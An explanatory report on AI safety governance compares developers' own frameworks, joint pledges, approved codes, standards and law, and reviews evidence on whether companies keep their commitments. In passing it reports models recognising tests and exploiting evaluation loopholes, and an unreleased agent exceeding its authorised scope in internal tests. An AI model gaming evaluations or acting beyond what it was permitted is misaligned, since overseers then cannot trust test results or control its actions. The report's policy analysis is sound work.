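# Voluntary codes and independently approved standards for AI safety

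## What separates a voluntary code from an independently approved standard?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer questions across the sciences and carry out long tasks on their own. Governments and researchers worry that such a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, help criminals break into computer systems, or act outside its operators' control. So far, the developers themselves have written most of the rules against these dangers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It also found that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun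 to turn parts of it into law.

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies in response. A voluntary code is a set of commitments that firms can sign but are not legally required to. An approved code is one that a regulator or other independent body has examined against stated criteria and accepted. Governments, standards bodies and some AI companies now want more independent approval. Independent approval could mean approving the text of a code or inspecting a company, and a body that does one may never do the other.

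Any arrangement of this kind has to answer four separate questions:

- Who writes the rule?
- Who approves it?
- Who checks conduct?
- What follows a breach?

Whether a code has outside approval is separate from whether outsiders check a company's work. A regulator may approve a code without ever visiting a laboratory, and a company may let outsiders test its models under a rule it wrote itself and nobody else approved. Sorting arrangements into "voluntary" and "mandatory" hides most of these differences.

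The comparison below also covers technical standards and legal duties. A technical standard is a document, usually produced by a standards body, with requirements or test methods precise enough to check. Certification is an outside body's written statement that a firm, process or product meets a standard. The table gives typical answers, and some schemes differ.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who approves it | Who checks conduct | What follows a breach |
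|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety framework | The developer | Its own leadership | The developer, sometimes with testers it invites | Criticism and lost trust |
| Joint pledge | Companies, with the government or host that convenes them | The signatories | Mostly each signatory for itself | Criticism and lost trust |
| Approved code | Usually industry, sometimes outside experts | A regulator or other independent body | Depends on the scheme | Loss of approved status, sometimes a penalty |
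| Technical standard with certification | Members of a standards body | The standards body | A certifier | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| Legal duty | A legislature, often with a regulator filling in detail | The legislature | A regulator or court | Fines or orders, sometimes compensation |

All five arrangements could contain the same rule, that developers test a model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. Because the tests were inconclusive, someone had to decide how much uncertainty was tolerable and which safeguards would address it. The five arrangements differ largely in who makes that decision and whether anyone can overrule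 it.

### Inside a safety framework

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the research organisation METR compared the three detailed frameworks then in print: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. By the time of a later edition there were twelve, with new ones from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The frameworks differ in wording and ambition but have much the same parts.

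The first part is a set of capability thresholds. METR defines a threshold as the level of a specific ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new mitigations. The three early frameworks covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) and the automation of AI research. For biological weapons, a developer might set the threshold at the point where the model could help someone with a basic science education do work that otherwise takes a specialist.

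Developers use evaluations to measure how close a model is to a threshold. According to METR, companies intend these tests to bring out a model's full capabilities, and plan to run them during training, before deployment and afterwards. A tester who asks once and records a refusal learns little about what the model can do, because a hostile user will rephrase, retry and add tools. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

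Safeguards tied to the thresholds come next. People in the field call this an "if-then" commitment. If tests show that a model is near the biological threshold, the developer tightens security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the developer's controls. The developer may also change how the model behaves for ordinary users, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests.

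Someone inside the company then has to sign. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, reproduces the procedure from an older version of Anthropic's policy. Staff who believed a model was well below a threshold had to write a capability report with the test findings, an affirmative argument that the threshold was still far off, and recommendations on deployment. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also included a plan for staff to report suspected non-compliance anonymously to the same officer. The procedure has some value because a named person has to take responsibility for a written argument, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the model.

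In version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave a role to a body a little further from management. It authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Of the four questions, this affects the one about checking but not the one about authorship.

The company also has the power to amend the text. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework", and it explained the third version as a response to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. A developer has decent reasons to keep this power, since the science moves quickly and a threshold that looked sensible two years ago may now be in the wrong place. The trust's new powers were themselves added by amendment. But a developer can also use amendments to weaken its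 commitments. If it found its model at the biological threshold a week before launch, it could raise the threshold, publish a note of the change and still comply fully with its own framework. A framework of this kind gives outsiders no way to prevent a developer from breaking or loosening its promises.

### What a shared pledge adds

Since 2023 companies have also put their names to, or helped to write, a series of joint texts:

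- In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included security testing before release.
- In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each would publish a safety framework for severe risks.
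- In November 2026, some weeks after a separate White House accord, six states and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit reported.
- In December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten general statements that grew out of a meeting King Charles III had convened in September, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

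The biological rule differs in each. The wording of the White House commitments comes close to it. The companies promised internal and external testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts and addressing biosecurity among other risks. They did not specify what a test must contain or what result should stop a release.

The Seoul commitments are much more demanding on paper. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it chose them, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. A definition at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text does not appoint anyone to make that assessment. The companies set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments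 "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework. Under that wording, a company can keep the promise by openly stating that it involves no outsiders.

The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons. The February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations joined later.

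The Paris call does more about checking. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of its promises. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to malicious uses, including biological ones. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways of shutting those systems down. These commitments would be a real change for the biological rule, because readers could compare companies' results instead of relying on each company's own description.

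Much of the difference lies in who signs and how the commitments are carried out and enforced. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the signatory companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit noted that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China were missing, and that nobody had yet explained how enforcement would work. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or system of sanctions.

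The Dumfries House Principles are the most general of the four. Under them, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) relays a passage, quoted by The Guardian, in which the drafters accept that absolute limits on biological weapons will require an international agreement. IT-Online reports that the drafters did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to fault them for the lack of one. Still, the pledges have not become stricter with each round, since the 2024 text is far more specific than the December 2026 text about when to withhold a model.

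A joint pledge mainly changes who writes the rule. No company can amend the Seoul text alone, competitors have accepted the same wording, and a government can use its public list of names to embarrass a signatory. These pressures are modest, but a company that only writes its own framework faces none of them. Each signatory still chooses its own biological test and judges the result. The governments that announced the pledges lent them prestige, which is easy to confuse with approval. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones require a public authority to examine a company's framework against criteria before the company relies on it.

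### Approval, certification and law

An independent body must examine and accept the text of an approved code. Suppose a group of firms submits the sentence "we test our models for help with biological weapons before release". Working from its published criteria, the body might ask whether "release" includes first use inside the company, whether testers get a version of the model with its refusals switched off, and what result would stop the launch. The firms revise the text and the body accepts it. After that, no firm can weaken the rule on its own and still claim the approval. A scheme is called co-regulation when industry drafts the rules and a public authority approves them and can step in. In AI, the main case of official endorsement so far is the European code of practice for general-purpose models.

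Approving a firm's promise does not by itself verify that the firm keeps it. If the firm then runs a weak test for biological risks, the approver will probably not find out unless the scheme also makes someone responsible for checking.

An audit is an outside examination of whether a firm's claims are true and its practices meet stated criteria. The criteria can come from anywhere, including the firm's own framework, so an audit requires neither an approved code nor a technical standard. An auditor could ask a developer for the records of its biological tests and report whether the developer had done what it publicly promised. If the promise was vague, though, the auditor would have little to measure against, and almost any test would satisfy a claim such as "we tested the model".

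A technical standard deals with that vagueness by specifying a test. For the biological rule, a standard might require two groups of volunteers with no laboratory training to plan the same set of harmless stand-in tasks, one group using the model and the other using ordinary web search. Graders would score the plans without knowing which group produced them, and a gap between the groups' scores above a fixed size would count as crossing the threshold. The purpose of this detail is that two auditors working from the same standard should reach the same verdict.

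A common standard still has to be written. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) highlights a promise in the White House commitments to work with standards bodies on ways to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. That is a much narrower problem than measuring how much help an AI system gives with a weapon. Three years later, BetaKit reports, the Paris signatories were still agreeing to develop common technical standards.

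Once a standard exists, an outside body can certify either a company's process or its product against it. A process certificate would mean that the company has a procedure for biological testing and follows it, while a product certificate would mean that a particular model was tested and fell within the limit. Someone who sees only the word "certified" could easily mistake the first kind for the second.

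Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. Without it, a firm that employs no biologists could sell certificates for biological testing, and a developer could choose the most lenient certifier.

If a statute requires the biological test, a company that skips it breaks the law even if it never signed anything, and a regulator or court can impose a fine or issue an order. The statute would therefore also apply to the developers that stayed away from Paris.

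Law can be vague about method, however. A legislature might require "reasonable testing" and leave a regulator, a standards body or the developer to work out what that means. It might instead require each developer to publish a framework and follow it, in which case the state enforces a text that the company wrote and may still be free to rewrite. European law connects statutes to standards through harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. One scheme can therefore involve certification, approval and legal force, so the rows of the table are best read as features that a scheme can combine.

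Under either arrangement, the developer holds the model and knows the most about it, and its own staff may well run the test. The result can still be "could not rule out", and neither approval nor statute makes the underlying measurement easier.

### The dispute over outside approval

People who favour outside approval point out that a developer knows which tests it ran and the public does not. A promise is hard to believe when the party that made it can also interpret it, rewrite it and judge whether it has been kept. An independent body can close loopholes before anyone relies on the text, keep the wording fixed afterwards and, if it has access, check whether the developer is telling the truth. Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but, according to Infobae, told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies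 cannot go on deciding alone what happens. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that twenty countries had asked UN members to explore an international institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, was blunter about the Paris call in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to anything in the text, but said that without regulators and people to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before". He and the twenty countries wanted checking, not just approval of a document, and he also wanted regulators with power. Evidence that approving texts achieves little would therefore not count against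 either position.

Sceptics argue that outside approval adds documents and cost without changing conduct. An approver usually works from documents, so a firm that wants approval has a strong incentive to produce good ones. It hires compliance staff, writes procedures and appoints an officer but leaves its biological test unchanged, a pattern known as symbolic compliance. Sceptics also argue that approval can do harm. Experts spend time on forms, small developers pay proportionately more than large ones, and everyone is tied to an approved test that may no longer suit newer models. An official stamp might also make the public less cautious.

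Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. Sceptics can cite the first risk, along with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models increasingly recognise tests, which could make an approved biological test obsolete within a year or two. A standard that must be revised on a fixed schedule would meet part of the objection, but it would also add more of the procedure that sceptics dislike.

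Another objection, easily confused with the sceptical one, is political. Karadeglija reports that on the day the twenty countries issued their statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His objection concerns who should have authority over American companies, and a person could agree or disagree with it regardless of how effective they think domestic audits are.

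Advocates and sceptics of approval are partly making claims about different things, because approval can change what outsiders believe about a developer without changing what the developer does. If a developer already runs a careful biological test and acts on the result, approval changes nothing in its laboratory, as the sceptics would predict. But it may give outsiders their first good reason to distinguish this developer from a careless one, provided the approver looked closely enough to tell. An approved text alone probably would not stop a developer inclined to skip the test when a launch is running late, but an inspector with access and the power to impose a penalty might. If the test itself misses what the model can do, a developer could be honest, approved and certified and still release something dangerous. Advocates tend to have the careless developer in mind, while sceptics tend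 to think of a diligent one with a growing compliance department, so they disagree partly about which kind is more common.

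## Do developers keep the commitments they write for themselves?

The White House commitments of 2023 have had the closest outside check of any safety promises AI companies have made. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen signatories on what each had published to show that it had kept its promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of a little over half. All sixteen accepted essentially the same wording, so outsiders can compare their records.

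Safety frameworks are harder to check this way because each developer sets its own thresholds and can change them. The evidence on these frameworks comes from outside ratings and from what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, when restraint began to have serious downsides for them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The first seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and took the wording of every indicator from the commitments themselves. Three of the indicators are whether a company attacks its own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), whether it brings in outsiders to do the same, and whether these exercises cover every risk on the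 White House's list, which includes biological weapons.

The researchers gave each company a one or a zero on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A one meant that they had found company documents good enough to show that the company had done what the excerpt describes. A zero meant that the documents were too thin or that they had found none. They accepted only material that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They thought this was fairer because each company then controls its own score. They went through hundreds of documents, searching by hand and using Perplexity, an AI search service, as a supplement.

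Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial. That overstates it a little, because about half the scores were ones, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. If careful readers of the same documents can't agree whether a company kept a promise, the company has a lot of room to decide for itself.

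The overall average differs between versions of the paper. It is 52% in the abstract on the journal's page and 52.3% in the full version. In the conference proceedings, it is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The company and group scores below come from the proceedings, so 53.3% is the relevant average for comparison. A difference of one percentage point equals about five of the 480 scores and doesn't affect the argument.

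OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%) scored highest, followed by Amazon and Meta at 66.7% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's extra time explains the gap. They suspect that the commitments better matched what that group already did.

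The averages for the eight commitments, here from the full version, are much further apart.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies without such models passed automatically |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
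| Sharing information about risks | 50% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the US government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they cover every listed risk |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company passed on helping citizens to understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
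| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks |

The top score of 92% is partly a result of the scoring rule, which gave full marks to the roughly half of companies that had no models that produce sound or images. The companies that do make such models still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them followed the same industry standard, the Content Credentials of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A shared standard may have made the commitment easier to keep, or at least easier to prove, although a single commitment is weak evidence for this.

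The abstract in the proceedings keeps the 17% figure for model-weight security, but the results section gives 22.9%. Sixteen companies were scored on three indicators, for a total of 48 scores, and the gap between the two figures equals three passes. The difference probably comes from Palantir, which the appendix to the full version shows passing all three indicators by default because it does not build frontier models. Model-weight security is the weakest of the eight commitments on either figure.

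### Scoring one promise about insider threats

Insiders can also steal model weights, so the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", with protection to match what they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues made this one of the three indicators for model-weight security.

Anthropic scored one because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that an insider risk programme existed under one of the company's security standards. No other company had published anything comparable. OpenAI scored zero, with the note "No evidence found" and a reference to an article called "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Going by the title, OpenAI may well have been building such a programme, but an outside article could not count towards its score.

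Each indicator is worth a thirtieth of the total, or 3.3 percentage points, which is also OpenAI's entire lead over Anthropic. OpenAI would have doubled that lead by publishing a sentence like Anthropic's, without changing how closely it watched its staff. Without that sentence in its policy, Anthropic would have tied with Google. Anthropic promised a *robust* programme, but the researchers could not tell whether it would catch anyone.

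Anthropic lost a point on the neighbouring indicator, which covers whether a company gives access to the weights only to staff who need it. Its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not tie them specifically to the weights. OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, and had listed model weights among those resources. These rulings are reasonable as assessments of documents, but they give little idea of which company's weights would be harder to steal.

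### Disclosure and conduct

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a company might do everything it promised and still score badly. They also grant that a company could weaken its security by describing it in full. But they reply that at least one company passed each indicator on weight security, so the others could presumably disclose as much without harm.

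How much we can infer from a company's silence depends on what it stood to lose by publishing. A company that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, through a bug bounty, has good reason to advertise, because a bounty that nobody has heard of brings in no reports. When eight companies score zero on that commitment, the most likely explanation is that most of them had no such scheme for their AI systems. The same inference fails for insider threats, because a well-run company might prefer to keep its safeguards private.

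Published claims produce the opposite error. Amazon passed the indicator on reporting safety evaluations because it reported testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Cohere and Nvidia failed it because their published evaluations omitted those threats. The public did learn more from Amazon, but the pass doesn't show how hard Amazon's testers tried to draw out dangerous biological knowledge, or what result would have delayed the launch. Amazon failed a related indicator because it described its adversarial testing methods but not the results.

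The researchers also deliberately scored generously. Where the wording was vague, they gave the point for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signatures, drew on the kinds of evidence that Wang and colleagues excluded. It relayed an OpenAI whistleblower's account, first given to the Washington Post, that the company had rushed internal testing of its model GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's pass for internal red-teaming is based on its published account of testing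 a later model, o1. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can test one model carefully and rush another, but a single score based on its flagship model at the end of 2024 wouldn't show that difference.

The two sources disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty covers problems with its models. Wang and colleagues credited the company with extending the bounty to such problems, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed developers for the project AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that it excluded them. The scheme may have changed in the months between the two assessments, though the document that Wang and colleagues cite is OpenAI's 2023 announcement of it. Stein-Perlman thought that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover jailbreaks, which are tricks that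 get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which might be a precursor to self-copying.

So the scoring errs in both directions, and the true share of promises the companies kept could be higher or lower than 53.3%. The score is a decent measure of how much of its compliance a company was willing and able to show, which is useful because one stated aim of the commitments was to earn public trust.

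The score also doesn't show whether the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would surely have done so anyway, because capabilities sell models. Measuring the effect of a promise would require knowing what each company did beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it. They also want commitments to specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and to fit the company making them. Some signatories promised to guard model weights although they largely do not develop models. Anthropic had already done some of the suggested reporting on a web page that listed its commitments beside the actions it had taken on each.

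### The 2026 grades

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covers nine companies, including three from China. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used company documents, investigative journalism, outside benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

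Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew. They graded on an absolute scale, so in principle every company could have earned an A. They had no fixed weights to follow within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, using the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
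|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

OpenAI's C here and its 83% from Wang and colleagues measure different things, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI got worse. Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company could show that it had kept a particular promise, while the index's reviewers judged whether its practices were good enough. A developer that promises little and does exactly that would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

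The reviewers graded safety frameworks using four indicators devised by SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The indicators cover how a developer identifies risks, whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds, how it reduces the risks, and who inside the company is responsible. SaferAI publishes its own ratings of the same frameworks and gave the institute its underlying evidence, though the institute's reviewers did the grading. Any agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had worked separately.

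The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits" and a clear statement of who decides. It reported that OpenAI's leadership could override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks internally. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release. Under a framework like xAI's, a team could correctly record that its model had exceeded the biological threshold and still launch it on schedule without violating the framework.

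The index also provides evidence on the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. Wang and colleagues list Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the original sixteen signatories. Two years later, according to the institute, Z.ai had not published a framework. This is about as clear as a broken voluntary promise can be, because checking whether a framework exists requires no judgment of its quality. Mistral also signed, and the institute urged it to publish a "full" framework, so it may have already published something shorter. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework either, but they were not among the original sixteen.

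Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- for safety frameworks. The institute explains that these grades largely reflect the Chinese regulations the companies work under. That may be fair to companies whose government writes the rules, but it means the grades mix what a company has promised with what its government requires.

There are good reasons to be careful with the grades. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is also the central weakness of Wang and colleagues' method. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Reviewers who thought the dangers smaller would presumably have given higher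 grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection has some merit for a bank running a model on its own computers, but little in the biological example, where the concern is a user who would leave the controls out.

These objections count against the letter grades much more than against the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anyone can check that finding by comparing old and new documents. At least one reviewer said that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

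### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company used to promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic described the new version as based on what it had learned from the old one.

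There is a serious argument for the condition about competitors. Suppose two developers are close to the biological threshold, neither has good safeguards, and only the more cautious one stops. The world still gets the dangerous model from the other developer, and the one that stopped loses revenue, staff and influence over what happens next. On this view, a unilateral pause makes nobody safer, so a company might refuse to stop first even if it sincerely wants the whole industry to stop.

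Under the new wording, a developer does not have to pause when a rival is close behind, which is when it is most tempted to skimp on safeguards. At most one company can have a significant lead at any time, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one. If every developer adopted this wording, none would be committed to pausing in a close race, whatever its tests found.

Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their support depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms each could verify. The proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

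Anthropic openly rewrote its framework, withdrawing its earlier promise rather than breaking it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have kept that promise under pressure. California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the law does not restore a clause that Anthropic has already removed.

Two months later, however, version 3.2 of the policy let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of the company's risk reports. The institute also credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. By the summer, outsiders were therefore more likely to learn that a safeguard was inadequate, but had less reason to expect Anthropic to stop because of it.

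As far as the index can show, the damage to Anthropic's reputation was small. The institute told Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back", yet its overall grade stayed at C+ from the previous edition, and its B- for safety frameworks was the best of the nine. The institute made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so Anthropic did not stand out for it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, is more hopeful. He told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and he took responses from more than half of them as a sign that they were concerned.

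### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions later in 2026 are better evidence for self-restraint. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with Critical above High. In August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

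Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, first to a limited set of organisations. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said that paying ChatGPT users would get access over the coming days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI set these limits because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

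The framework seems to have had some effect here. A company that didn't take its framework seriously could have rated Astra merely High, with the inconclusive tests as an easy excuse. OpenAI instead put its flagship product in its own most alarming category, which invites attention from regulators, and held back a capability that many customers would want. Publicity may have been a motive for the label, since calling a model "too dangerous to release in full" also advertises it, but that explains the pause in internal work less well.

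Still, OpenAI released Astra with the Critical label. The label changed the terms of release, and OpenAI decided that those terms were safe enough. The company followed its framework if the safeguards were adequate for a model at that level and compromised it for a launch if they were not, but outsiders had no power to settle which. Only two months earlier, the index had criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its own safety advisers. In the biological case, a developer could likewise announce that its model had crossed the threshold, add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and be the only judge of whether the filter was good enough.

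OpenAI gave up more with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, exceeds its scope if its user asks it to examine one computer and it goes on to another without permission. Giving up the planned release of a leading model is a real sacrifice when competitors are moving fast, and it is evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that companies never let their own tests hold up a launch.

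The decision is weaker evidence that the framework held OpenAI back. The reported reason was a bad result in internal tests, and the reports do not connect it to a clause that required the company to stop. OpenAI might have made the same decision without a framework, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a commercial risk as well as a safety risk. Business customers do not want an agent that accesses systems without permission, and a company that sells one risks being sued.

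Developers often will not keep the commitments they write for themselves. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might work perfectly for every other paying customer, and its developer would lose nearly all the revenue from those customers by withholding it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do in that position, and Anthropic has withdrawn the promise that most directly addressed it.

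## Why would outside approval make a promise believable, and why might it not?

Outside approval can make a developer's promise more believable in two ways. An assessor may find out whether the developer already keeps the promise and tell everyone else. Or the prospect of an inspection and a penalty may give a careless developer a reason to start keeping it. The arithmetic below illustrates how much each can achieve, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers.

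### What a pass tells outsiders

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a developer follows its safety framework, and an assessor then passes it. Assessors make mistakes, so suppose this one passes 95% of the developers that follow their frameworks and 40% of those that don't. If it assessed 100 developers of each kind, 95 that follow their frameworks and 40 that don't would pass. Of those 135, 95 follow their frameworks, so the pass should raise your estimate from 50% to about 70%.

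| Share of non-followers that the assessor passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

Approval by the assessor in the bottom row is "mere procedure" in a precise sense, because the developer fills in the forms, pays the fee and gets its certificate, but nobody learns anything from it. Wrongful passes matter far more here than wrongful failures. If the lenient assessor in the middle row passed every good developer, belief after a pass would rise only from 70% to 71%.

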